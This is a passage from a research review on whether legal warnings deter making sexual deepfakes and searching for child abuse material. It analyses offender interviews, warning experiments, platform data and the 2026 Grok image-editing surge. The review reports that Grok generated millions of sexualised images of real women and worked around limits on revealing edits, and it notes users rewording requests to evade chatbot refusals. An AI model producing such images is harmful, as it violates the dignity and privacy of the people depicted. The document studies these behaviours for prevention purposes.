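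The ten interviewees were aged 22 to 53, with an average age of nearly 37, and eight were men. Curiosity about the technology was especially common among those over 35, who had grown up without it. Nova wanted "to see what's possible", and Malik was surprised by how simple the task was. Others wanted revenge on a former partner. Louis enjoyed the admiration of friends who asked how he had done it, and said nobody had told him not to send the images. Seven of the ten had also abused real intimate images.

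For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. They recruited them from online communities whose rules forbid fakes of real people, but three disclosed that they had made such fakes. Their motives were sexual gratification, boredom, status in the community and payment. Some interviewees had started making AI sexual content, though not necessarily of real people, because they became curious when a general-purpose tool refused a request. Refusals may therefore tempt a few users while stopping others.

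These motives affect how strong a deterrent has to be. Someone who just wants to see what an app can do probably gains little, so an extra step, a warning or the thought of an awkward conversation with the police might be enough to stop them. Someone determined to ruin a former partner gains much more and would be harder to stop. The survey answers suggest that the first kind of person is more common, which is mildly encouraging for legal education. But the answers may overstate how common, because people have good reason to say they were experimenting rather than trying to hurt someone.

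### What offenders say about harm, law and risk

Flynn and colleagues found that people could recognise sexual deepfakes as harmful in general while denying that their own had done harm. The researchers explain this partly with a theory by the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who in 1957 listed five ways offenders excuse themselves, including denying the injury and blaming the victim. Idris thought an image was harmful if the maker was malicious and tried to make it look real, and harmless if it was clearly a joke. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people altered and shared pictures of a member's former girlfriend, taken from her account on OnlyFans, a subscription site where people sell their own images. A couple of members objected, but the rest decided she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself.

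Neither excuse would help a defendant in England, where the creation offence requires no malice. Both still fit the idea that people infer the law from their morals, since they explain why somebody thought an act acceptable. But Flynn and colleagues heard these excuses after the event, and people may invent excuses to live with what they have done. An excuse invented afterwards could not have weakened the law's effect when the person decided to act.

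The interviewers asked the ten interviewees whether they had known that the police could charge them. The article covers their motives and their accounts of what they did but does not report their answers to that question, so there are only clues to what they knew.

Eugene, whose partner had cheated on him and left, set up false dating profiles in the partner's name and filled them with sexual deepfakes. He avoided photographs "that could be traced to me". He had evidently thought about being identified and responded by hiding better, as many Swedish file-sharers did. It is unclear whether he feared the police or only his former partner. Jesse sent fakes of a woman he had been involved with to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace, one of which included her adult daughter. Anyone in those groups could have named him to the police. He said he had known the harm he might cause and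 had felt "out of control" with anger. The maximum sentence probably played no part in his decision, and knowing more about it might not have stopped him.

None of the ten had faced any legal penalty, and only one had heard a victim threaten to go to the police. Three of the fifteen victims had tried to report the abuse, but the police took no action, advising one woman to change her phone number and telling another to delete the photo. Flynn and colleagues argue that this absence of consequences makes the abuse seem less serious. In Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, Flynn adds that easy tools and the acceptance of harmless face-swaps can weaken deterrence. Both arguments are plausible, but the article doesn't show that the ten had expected to go unpunished.

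Other figures suggest that this expectation would be realistic. Turner reports that only 4% of people who took their case to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for victims of intimate image abuse, also went to the police. In the Crest survey, 51% of the roughly 100 people who said they had been victims of a sexual deepfake had reported it to the police. The two groups differ, and the helpline's figure covers real images as well as fakes, but the gap is too wide for both figures to describe victims in general. If the helpline's figure is closer to the rate for all victims, the 5% chance of punishment in the worked example was too high, since most reports do not end in a conviction.

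Motives show only indirectly what would have stopped these people. Offenders in the American survey that McGlynn and Toparlak cite mostly named criminal penalties, but the Australian interviews suggest that other people might also have stopped them. Louis's friends admired the images, and in Deon's group the objectors lost the argument. An objector who could have said "this is a crime, and all of us are in it" would have had a stronger case than one who could only say it was unkind. This is a guess, since nobody recorded the conversation, but it is one way knowledge of the law could matter even when the person making the image has none.

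### Does offending under a law show that the law failed?

Umbach and colleagues surveyed people in ten countries and found that those in countries with specific laws still reported offending. They wrote that this suggested the laws were "inadequate to deter perpetration". The table gives their figures for offending and their description of each country's law at the time. The last column gives the range that probably contains the true figure.

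| Country | Law on sexual deepfakes in mid-2023 | Had made, shared or threatened to share one | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crime in four states | 2.6% | 1.8–3.5% |
| Australia | Crime to distribute in some states and territories | 2.4% | 1.6–3.3% |
| South Korea | Prohibited nationally | 1.2% | 0.7–1.8% |
| Mexico | None | 1.2% | 0.8–1.8% |
| France | None | 1.1% | 0.7–1.8% |
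| Spain | None | 0.8% | 0.4–1.3% |
| Denmark | None | 0.7% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Poland | None | 0.5% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Netherlands | None | 0.4% | 0.1–0.7% |
| Belgium | None | 0.3% | 0.1–0.7% |

Offending in places that ban the images does not show that the bans fail to deter, just as burglaries do not show that burglary laws deter no burglars. A law deters if fewer people offend than would have offended without it, and a single survey measures only how many people offended with the law in place. If 4.8% of Australians would have offended had no state banned the images, the laws halved offending, but if 2.4% would have offended anyway, the laws had no effect. Umbach and colleagues would have recorded 2.4% in both cases.

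Comparing the countries with each other does not supply the missing number. Offending averages 2.1% in the three countries with some law and 0.7% in the seven without, more likely because legislators act first where the problem is already large than because laws cause offending. South Korea had a national prohibition and France had none, yet their likely ranges are identical. France may have had fewer people inclined to offend.

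The survey also asked about anything respondents had done since the age of 18, so an American who made a deepfake video in 2018 would count as an offender even if their state banned such videos only later. Only four American states had a specific law, and about 46 of the 1,780 Americans had offended, which is too few to compare those four states with the rest.

People may be less willing to admit to an act in places where it is a crime, even in an anonymous survey, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

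Later in the same article, Umbach and colleagues argue more convincingly that a law can deter only if people know the consequences of breaking it and courts punish those who do, and that very few people had faced prosecution even where laws existed. This is a sound reason to expect weak deterrence. They also infer that few people know the law, because only 28% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography. This inference is weaker because they did not ask about the law. Everyone who makes a deepfake has heard of deepfakes, so the ignorance of the other 72% reveals little about what offenders know.

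The rise in the Australian rate from 2.4% in the earlier survey to 3.5% in the newer one doesn't show that Australia's 2024 federal law failed or backfired. The newer survey counted still images as well as videos and drew its respondents from a different company's panel. Like the earlier one, it also counted everything since the age of 18, which could include incidents from before the law. The American rate was 2.6% in both surveys, but that comparison is unreliable for the same reasons.

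A fair test would ask people the same question, about the past year only, before and after a law changed, both in the place that changed it and in a similar place that did not. If the law cut offending by a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%, the survey would need about 9,000 people in each place in each round just to have a good chance of detecting the fall within the place that changed its law. The ten-country survey had about 1,650 people in each country. Records of what people search for, visit and upload cover far more people than any questionnaire and do not depend on people admitting what they did.

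## Experiments that tell people the law

Experimenters can randomly choose who receives a legal warning, so that any later difference in behaviour comes from the warning and not from the kind of people who saw it. But a warning can affect behaviour in several ways. Suppose someone heading for a nudify site meets a page with the words "making these images is a crime". The page may raise q, the person's belief that the act is criminal. It may also raise p, if the person infers that somebody is watching, and it adds to f, because the person has to click again to continue. If half the visitors give up, researchers can't tell which of these stopped them unless another group sees the same page with neutral wording.

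### A decoy site in Australia

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, gave Australian men an apparently real chance to share a sexual image and recorded who took that chance. Between August 2019 and March 2020, they ran a men's fitness website with adverts for a fake pornography site. The adverts promised free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Most visitors came through social media adverts aimed at men aged 18 to 22. The researchers estimate that the participants, who did not know about the experiment, were mainly men aged 18 to 32.

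The fitness site had visitors from nearly 29,000 internet addresses, and 528 people clicked on the pornography advert. Software sent some of them straight to the fake site's front page. Others first saw a full-screen warning: "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18." It carried the endorsement of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, and visitors had to dismiss it to continue. A third group saw the same warning with a nine-second animation of a man uploading an image and then facing arrest. On the front page, everybody could click "enter" or "exit". Those who entered found a notice that the site was down for maintenance, so nobody uploaded anything.

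| Group | People | Reached the front page | Clicked "enter" | Odds of not entering, relative to no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 (60%) | 1 |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 (43%) | 1.98 |
| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 (38%) | 2.45 |

The odds are the number of people who did not enter divided by the number who did. The likely range is 1.2 to 3.2 for the text warning and 1.5 to 3.9 for the animated one, and the difference between the two warnings could be due to chance. The text warning stopped about 17 of every 100 people who clicked on the advert.

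The warning probably did not work by teaching people the law. It was about images of under-18s, while the advert asked for an image of a woman, so a man with a photograph of his 25-year-old girlfriend would have learned nothing about his own case. Most people already know that sexual images of children are illegal. Prichard and colleagues think the warning made the site seem riskier, and that some visitors may have wondered whether it contained child abuse images. They expect that a warning about the crime of sharing images of adults would have worked even better on people tempted to do that. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

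The experiment also had no group that saw a full-screen page with neutral words, so the extra click may explain some of the 17. In the table, among people who reached the front page, 78% of those who had dismissed the text warning clicked "enter", compared with 64% of those who had seen no warning. The warning seems to have removed many visitors who would have left at the front page anyway, and a blank page with a "continue" button might have removed some of them too.

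The group sizes are also odd. Prichard and colleagues attribute them to a randomising algorithm that does not guarantee equal numbers. But if each person had an equal chance of joining each group, all three groups would almost certainly have had between 145 and 210 people. Either the software used unequal chances, which would be harmless, or records went missing unevenly, perhaps when the researchers deleted repeat visits and automated traffic. Uneven losses could bias the comparison if the people missing from the no-warning group differed from the rest.

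Two related experiments help to separate the effect of a warning's wording from the effect of the click needed to get past it. In the first, the same team used the fitness site from 2017, with "barely legal" pornography as the bait. Of the people who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter, compared with 50% of those who saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) report that messages about harm had a smaller effect in this kind of experiment, too small to distinguish from chance. Since every message required the same click, this suggests that mentioning the law had an effect of its own.

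The later experiment suggests that the threat did not add very much. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, randomly assigned 474 people to see no message, a deterrent message or one of two therapeutic messages. Three-quarters of those who saw no message tried to enter the site, compared with between 35% and 47% of the others. The deterrent message multiplied the odds of turning back by about five, and the therapeutic ones by about four and three. If an offer of help can achieve most of what a threat does, much of the effect probably comes from interrupting people and making them think. That fits Robinson and Darley's point that people often know a rule but do not apply it when they act.

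Warnings may also work for offences that everyone knows are illegal. Prichard and colleagues (2022) cite research in which letters showed some promise in reducing insurance fraud and tax evasion. They also cite a study of warnings to people who break into computer systems. But insurers and tax offices know whom to write to, and a letter from them suggests that someone is checking. Nobody can identify in advance the people who will commit fraud with a cloned voice, so the warning would probably have to come from the voice-cloning service.

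### Google's rewritten warning

Search engines can warn millions of people at the moment they look for something illegal. Since 2013, Google has shown a box above the results when its software classifies a search as seeking child sexual abuse material. In the six months to January 2025, the box appeared on about 20 million searches a month, some of them innocent searches for news stories. In most countries, the box stated that the material was illegal and listed where to report it.

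On 12 February 2025, Google replaced this box in eleven countries. Google kept the statement that the material was illegal, added that the material was harmful and had serious consequences, and gave the most prominent place to anonymous, confidential help for people worried about their own behaviour. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google employees, measured the effect in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*. Google had not randomised the change, so they used difference-in-differences, comparing nine of the eleven countries with Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google never showed a box.

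The researchers studied about 1.07 million search sessions from 17 January to 20 May 2025, each containing at least one search for abuse material. A session is a fairly continuous spell of searching that lasts from a few minutes to a day. They measured the share of sessions in which the person made another such search. After the new box appeared, that share was 3.8 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison countries, with a likely range of 2.6 to 5.0. When the researchers compared only European countries with each other, the fall was 5.6 points.

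Both boxes mentioned illegality, so the result compares two wordings and layouts. The 3.8-point difference would look the same whether telling people the law had already stopped half of them or none. The result does suggest that a bare statement of illegality can be improved on. But Google changed the description of the consequences, the order of the links and the offer of help all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

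The comparison has some weak points. The researchers had less than four weeks of data from before the change, which is a short time to check that the two groups of countries were moving in parallel. They abandoned a second comparison, between languages within the same countries, because it failed that check. In late March, the arrest of a former Danish politician also led many Danes to search Google for the case. Such people typically search once and stop, so they made the comparison countries look better and probably hid part of the new box's effect.

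Only 0.73% of sessions in the nine countries included a click on a link to a help service. Even if everyone who clicked also stopped searching, most of the 3.8-point fall must have come from people who stopped without clicking. In the UK, which already had a "seek help" button, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. The helplines also had more visitors, ranging from about one extra a day in Ireland to 58 in Germany.

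### Pornhub's warning and chatbot

Since February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub has shown a warning to British users who search for terms associated with child abuse. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that told users such material was illegal and directed them to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's helpline. The charity reports that one message stopped further searches in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, and describes this as a deterrent effect.

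In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) examined 2.18 million Pornhub sessions with at least one warning and found that almost 82% had only one. This figure does not measure the warning's effect, because nobody knows how many people would have searched only once without it. If 80 in every 100 would have stopped anyway, the warning stopped about two. Pornhub did not supply data from before February 2021, so the researchers had no baseline for comparison. The searchers also did not get the results they wanted, which could have led them to stop whatever the message said.

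The site's method of counting sessions may also inflate the figure. It recognised returning visitors by a cookie stored in the browser, so someone who searched for abuse material on five evenings, using a private window each time, could appear as five people who each saw one warning and gave up. The list of search terms was also broad and included ambiguous phrases. One user told the chatbot that the search had been an accident.

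Changes over time are better evidence, though not strong. The share of British searches on the site that triggered a warning fell between July 2021 and June 2023. In July 2021, when there was a warning but no chatbot, about 101 in every 100,000 searches triggered it. A year later, with the chatbot running, the rate was 80. In July 2023, when the chatbot was off for four weeks, it was 88. This looks like an effect of the chatbot, but the site had also reworded the warning twice in the preceding two months, and there was no similar site for comparison. After the chatbot returned in August, the rate was no different from before the chatbot existed, although that finding is based on only a few weeks of data.

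Helpline records give some evidence of how the warning worked. Staff identified 68 calls and chats that the warning or chatbot had apparently prompted. Some callers panicked after a single warning and thought they might be on a watch list or on their way to jail. The message had raised p for these people, perhaps far above the real chance of arrest. Others called to ask how to get rid of the warning. Some chatbot users were angry and insisted that they had done nothing wrong, which Scanlan and colleagues take as a sign that they did not understand that the content was illegal. Some people therefore seem to need to be told that even child abuse images are illegal.

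### Nine messages on the dark web

An experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for Tor, best separates the effect of a message's wording from the effect of blocking a search. Tor is a network that hides its users' internet addresses. Ahmia blocks any search that contains one of 1,281 terms linked to child abuse and instead shows a page with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. Ó Ciardha and colleagues tested nine versions of that page between September and November 2025. One was neutral and only described the programme. The other eight were negative and positive versions of messages about legal consequences, harm to children, the reader's ability to change, and the reader's own distress. The negative legal message warned of arrest and of losing relationships, a job or freedom.

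On most of the 70 days, Ahmia showed one message all day and switched to the next message the following day. On every tenth day, it picked a message at random for each blocked search, which produced 162,873 randomised warnings. Everyone who got these warnings saw the same block and layout, and only the wording differed.

People who saw the neutral page clicked through to help 12.2% of the time. All eight other messages got more clicks. The negative message about harm did best, multiplying the odds of a click by 1.76, which raises the rate to about 20%. The legal messages had a middling effect, and the messages about distress had the smallest. Before September, an older and more cluttered page got clicks only 8.7% of the time, so simplifying the page probably helped as well.

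People who click for help may still keep searching. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also checked whether the share of Ahmia searches containing a blocked term changed. They found no sign that it changed when the campaign began or that it differed between messages. On this evidence, a threat of arrest reduced searching no more than a bland description of a self-help programme.

That finding is weaker than it sounds. Ahmia keeps no record of individual users, so the researchers could only compare daily totals. If a legal warning on Monday persuaded some people to stop for good, Tuesday's total would fall too, even though Tuesday had a different message. The estimate for the start of the campaign is compatible with either a 25% fall or a 13% rise in the odds of a banned search. The easiest people to deter may also have left already, since such searches on Ahmia fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while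 total use doubled. A threat of arrest is also less believable on a network people use because it makes them hard to trace.

People's opinions of a warning are a poor guide to how searchers will respond to it. In University of Kent studies summarised in Safe Online's *Deterrence and help-seeking* (2024), people who rated hypothetical warnings thought that messages about illegality and harm would be best at stopping searches, and that messages about relieving distress or gaining control would be best at encouraging people to seek help. On Ahmia, however, a message about harm drew the most clicks for help, and messages about distress drew the fewest of the eight messages.

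The same caution applies to Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), which includes a survey of more than 6,000 people searching for abuse material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. The figure combines these two very different outcomes.

### Warnings about fake nudes

All these searchers were looking for images that are widely known to be illegal, or for something close to them. Someone looking for a nudify tool who, like the person in the worked example, is unsure whether using one is a crime has more to learn from a legal warning. But people who search for child abuse images have reason to fear disgrace as well as prison, and the warning reminds them of both. A man who thinks fake nudes are funny would feel less of that fear. The existing experiments could therefore either understate or overstate the effect of a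 warning about deepfakes.

Rao and Thakur (2025), in *Think Twice Before You Search*, consider warning messages for people who search social media or search engines for intimate images shared without consent, whether real or AI-generated. They focus on search because looking for such images can lead people to share them, make them, or see them as normal. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *November U.S. Newsletter* (2025), the work grew out of a group in which technology companies, organisations that support survivors, and privacy experts discuss image-based abuse. The paper is mainly about how to design warnings, and a trial would be needed to measure how much they reduce abuse.

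Search engines are a sensible place to put a warning, because the owners of nudify sites don't want to scare off customers. The warning is harder to word than one about child abuse images. "Making a fake nude of someone without their consent is a crime, even if you never share it" is accurate in England and Wales but misleading as a statement of American federal law. Google already shows different warning boxes in different countries and could do the same for nudify searches, but within the United States it would need to keep up with each state's law.

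A good trial would have four groups. One would see ordinary search results, another a neutral page that takes a click to dismiss, another the same page with a statement of the law, and the last a page about the harm to the person in the picture. If 60% of the first group went on to a nudify site, compared with 50% of those shown the neutral page and 43% of those shown the legal statement, the 10-point difference would be the effect of the obstacle and the 7-point difference the effect of the law. To have a good chance of detecting the 7-point difference, the trial would need about 800 people in each group, or 3,200 in total. The Australian decoy site took seven months to attract 528 people, but a large search engine could probably find 3,200 within days, so the companies are much better placed than universities to answer the question. Umbach and colleagues similarly urge companies to introduce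 warnings in ways that allow a randomised trial.

### Schools and public campaigns

Lessons and campaigns reach people before they are tempted, and can reach teenagers, whom the researchers could not ethically recruit to the decoy site. But pupils have to remember a lesson weeks or months later in a group chat, a problem that on-screen warnings avoid.

British campaigns have concentrated on real nudes. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025), a charity that works against child abuse images online, commissioned Think Before You Share to help teenagers resist pressure to share their own or other people's images. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University did the groundwork, and according to the university's *Talk about awkward*, the project aimed to improve awareness of what happens when children share each other's nudes without consent.

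This advice applies only partly to deepfakes. "Don't pass it on" applies equally to a fake. But never sending anyone a nude doesn't protect a girl from a classmate who uses an app to turn her holiday photograph into one. The lesson has to be aimed at the classmate, who may not think of the result as a nude, and it has to cover making the image as well as sharing it.

Campaign designers often choose messages by asking young people what they think of them. *Internet Matters x Nominet research* (Reeves, 2023) describes panels that judged the strength of messages from existing campaigns against nude-sharing. Panels are useful for finding out whether a message is confusing or embarrassing. But the Kent ratings differed from the clicks on Ahmia, so a panel's favourite may not be the message most likely to change behaviour.

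Teenagers may also react differently from adults. Prichard and colleagues (2022) describe an American study in which people judged warnings meant to keep users away from legal pornography. Adolescents thought the warning that "police may be called" was less effective than adults did, possibly because they understood the technology well enough to doubt it. Prichard and colleagues argue that a plain statement that an act is an offence should be more believable, because it is true and includes no promise about what the police will do. This seems right for a school lesson, since pupils can check the law, and a teacher who threatens a police visit that never comes will quickly lose credibility.

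The Center for Democracy & Technology's *New CDT Research Surfaces Widespread Tech-Powered Sexual Harassment in K-12 Public Schools* reports survey findings that American schools focus disproportionately on severe consequences for pupils who share intimate images, real or fake, at the expense of prevention and support for victims. If pupils learn from punishment as Philippe's French defendants did, quietly expelling one boy may teach very little to anyone outside his circle.

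A trial that measured behaviour would need to be large. If 3% of pupils would otherwise make a fake nude in a given year and a lesson cut that to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because they would have to assign whole schools rather than individual pupils, and pupils in the same school influence each other. They would also have to rely on pupils to admit what they had done. Testing whether pupils know the law a year after the lesson would be far cheaper. It would not show that the lesson prevented any fakes, but a lesson that pupils have forgotten by then is unlikely to be preventing many.

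### After the warning

The warnings on Google and the decoy site had immediate effects, but nobody followed the same people beyond a single session or visit, so those who stopped searching may have started again later. On Pornhub, Scanlan and colleagues found that the intervention became less effective over time, most clearly after the first three months, and that fewer and fewer users asked the chatbot about help. They think users may have grown used to seeing the same message. Users who repeatedly dismiss a legal warning without consequence also learn that the real chance of punishment is low, which can weaken deterrence.

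The researchers also could not see where people went. Google's records look the same whether a person stops searching or switches to Tor. On Pornhub, many of those who had arrived looking for abuse material stayed and watched legal videos, which is a better outcome than displacement, but the site could not know what they did elsewhere. Displacement is a bigger worry for nudify tools because they are so easy to replace. A search engine's warning could turn away a fifth of searchers without reducing the number of fakes people make.

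The experiments counted clicks on "enter" at a decoy site, which fall short of the offence of uploading a picture of a girlfriend. Prichard and colleagues accept that some visitors may only have been curious about the pornography. If the warning turned away mostly these visitors, who would never have uploaded anything, it prevented less abuse than the 17 points suggest. If it also stopped men who had a picture ready, it prevented more abuse than any survey would reveal.

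An experiment on a mainstream chatbot that requires an account could close much of this gap, because the company's records would include the attempts themselves. If the chatbot refuses these requests, the company could randomly vary the refusal, telling some users only "I can't help with that" and others that making the image is a crime where they live. Both groups would face the same obstacle. The company could then count how many users in each group tried again over the following months, including those who reworded the request to get around the refusal. It would not know who had gone to a nudify site instead unless it asked them.

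## Online activity before and after laws, site closures and tool limits

A company that turns a user away rarely learns whether that person gave up or went elsewhere. Researchers can investigate this by counting what people post, request or generate on the sites and tools they might turn to. The most complete measurements cover the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act in spring 2025 and the limits that the social network X placed on its chatbot, Grok, in January 2026.

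### Three sites after the House vote

The US House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it, so it was almost certain to become law. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, and nobody has confirmed that the vote led to the closure.

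Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites. One was 4chan's adult request board, where people ask strangers to find, identify or make sexual images. The researchers left the other two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. Site A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes. Site B is an image-sharing site where users label their uploads by category. The weekly post counts run from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote.

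Simply comparing counts from before and after would mislead, because activity on such sites rises and falls for many reasons. For each deepfake category, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other pornographic categories on the same site. Software chose the weights so that the average followed the deepfake category as closely as possible before the vote. For example, if a mix of 60% of one category's weekly posts and 40% of another's had tracked the deepfake category until April, the same mix after April would estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure. The estimated effect would be the gap between that estimate and the real count.

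Gaps can also open by chance, so the researchers ran a placebo test. They treated each of the other categories in turn as if the events had affected it, built a control for it, and measured how much worse the control fitted after April than before. On site A, the fit worsened more for the fakes section than for any of the other 26 sections. By chance alone, it would rank first one time in 27, which gives a p-value of 0.037.

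| Site and category | What they counted each week | Average gap | Rank in the placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
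| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The increase on site A was about half of the section's average weekly posts over the whole year. On 4chan, the researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

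### Awareness without deterrence?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that for many users of these sites "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". If that is right, explaining the law to these users would achieve little. But the researchers counted posts and did not ask users what they knew. Someone who has never heard of the Act and someone who knows it well but expects no punishment would both go on posting, so the counts cannot show which kind of user was more common.

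The finding about deterrence also has problems because the study treats the vote and the closure, which came a week apart, as one event. When a big site closes, its users go elsewhere. If the closure had added 1,000 posts a week to site A and fear of the new law had prevented 263, the researchers would have measured the same gap of 737.

Users displaced from MrDeepfakes probably do not explain the whole rise. Site A gained about 2,600 more newly active contributors over the 23 weeks than expected from the control, but earlier researchers counted only 1,880 people who had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes. The comparison is rough because anyone who had not posted for two months counted as newly active, and some people who had only watched on MrDeepfakes may have started posting on Site A.

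The rise on site A also began in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, the deadline for sites to assess their risks under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was 763 posts and 103 contributors. The researchers suggest that some users may have followed the news and moved early. Site A would have been a sensible place to go, because it seems to ignore removal requests and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Such a move would be evidence of legal awareness, at least among those users.

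But a better AI tool would produce the same pattern. The comparison categories contain ordinary pornography, so a tool that made fakes easier to produce would not affect them. If such a tool spread among members of site A in March, posts in the fakes section would rise while posts in the comparison categories stayed flat, regardless of what Congress did.

The categories on site B raise a similar doubt. Its "AI-generated" label covers any AI-made content, including pictures of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" label, for images altered to look like somebody else, is closer to the definition of a sexual deepfake, and posting under it did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accept that users may also have changed how they label posts.

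4chan had the largest rise but the weakest statistical support. With only ten categories to compare, the p-value could not have fallen below 0.10, so the result could not have met the usual standard of 0.05. The whole site was also offline from 14 to 25 April, and a backlog of requests may have inflated the count in the first weeks after the vote. The Act makes it a crime to publish a fake but not to request one, so a rise in requests does not necessarily mean a rise in the federal offence.

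The data end in September 2025, before the platforms' removal duties applied and before any court had sentenced anyone under the Act. The criminal provisions were not in force for the first three of the 23 weeks. The study therefore tested a new law with almost no visible enforcement. Even so, posts labelled "AI-generated" on site B fell slightly until mid-June before rising sharply, which may have been a brief deterrent effect. Site A and 4chan showed no such fall. In Sweden, internet traffic dropped as soon as the 2009 file-sharing law took effect, but that law, unlike the American one, made users easier to identify.

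Earlier closures also moved activity instead of ending it. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. That year, two large sites for sex adverts closed within two weeks of Congress passing two anti-trafficking bills. Research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that, within months, adverts and visits had increased significantly on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law.

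### What forum users say about the law

Forum conversations give some direct evidence of what these users know. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running thread about making sexual deepfakes, on a different 4chan board from the one above, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. In October, one 4chan user asked what had happened with the new American law and whether anyone had been arrested. Another answered no, and added that people still posted celebrity fakes every day.

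Those two users knew that a law existed and thought the chance of punishment was close to zero, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had supposed. Medeiros and colleagues report that many members were familiar with the regulations and unconcerned by them, but did not count them. Anyone who had heard of the Act and stopped posting would be missing from the thread.

Users sometimes misunderstood the law. In August 2025, one wrote that AI pornography of celebrities was still legal in Britain because the law covered only child abuse images and revenge porn. The user was right that England's offence of creating such images was not yet in force, but sharing them without consent was already a crime there. Another preferred to share in groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app that requires no identifying information, because that "isn't technically covered in the law". That was uncertain, because the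 Act does not define "publish". Legal education could correct both mistakes, but it might not change people's behaviour if they still expect no punishment.

Long-standing members wrote 8% of the posts in the thread but 34% of the mentions of Session. According to another user, one admired maker of deepfake tools shared files only by torrent because he was American. If he was worried about the law, torrents were a poor choice, because BitTorrent users reveal their internet addresses to each other. The Act seems to have affected where these people shared more than whether they shared. Counts of public posts miss activity in private groups, so the rise that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured could understate total activity.

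### Grok before and after its limits

Grok has a public account on X. In December 2025, any user could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appeared in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) notes that making and spreading a fake had previously taken four steps: finding a tool, uploading a picture, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, one public reply replaced all four, so f in the earlier inequality fell almost to zero.

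The craze took off on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 65%, or about three million, using a broader definition that included men and children.

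| Date | What changed | What researchers and reporters measured |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December 2025 | Image editing was already available | 311,762 images |
| 31 December–8 January | Musk posted the bikini picture | More than 4.4 million images |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limited Grok's images there to paying users | The number of images fell sharply |
| 13–14 January | X had announced no further limit before the 14th | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half |
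| 14–15 January | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| 19 February–27 March | Both limits were in place | About 3% of conversations in which Grok made an image were fulfilled requests for an intimate one |

On 3 January, before X changed the tool, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that a few days later, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours. The threat did not end the craze, though nobody knows how high the count would have been without it. Users who had just watched Musk joke about bikini pictures also had little reason to take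 the threat seriously.

The restriction to paying users had a much clearer effect. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified accounts generated 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. If those accounts had kept generating images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. This roughly indicates how much a modest charge can reduce image generation when most users are only playing, although the charge also stops people with harmless requests.

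The reason the images themselves became less revealing is less clear. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected its second sample on 13 and 14 January and interpreted the decline as a sign that X had installed safeguards. But X did not announce its block on such edits until the 14th. X may have tightened its filters before the announcement, but users may also have tired of the joke, or paying customers may have wanted different pictures.

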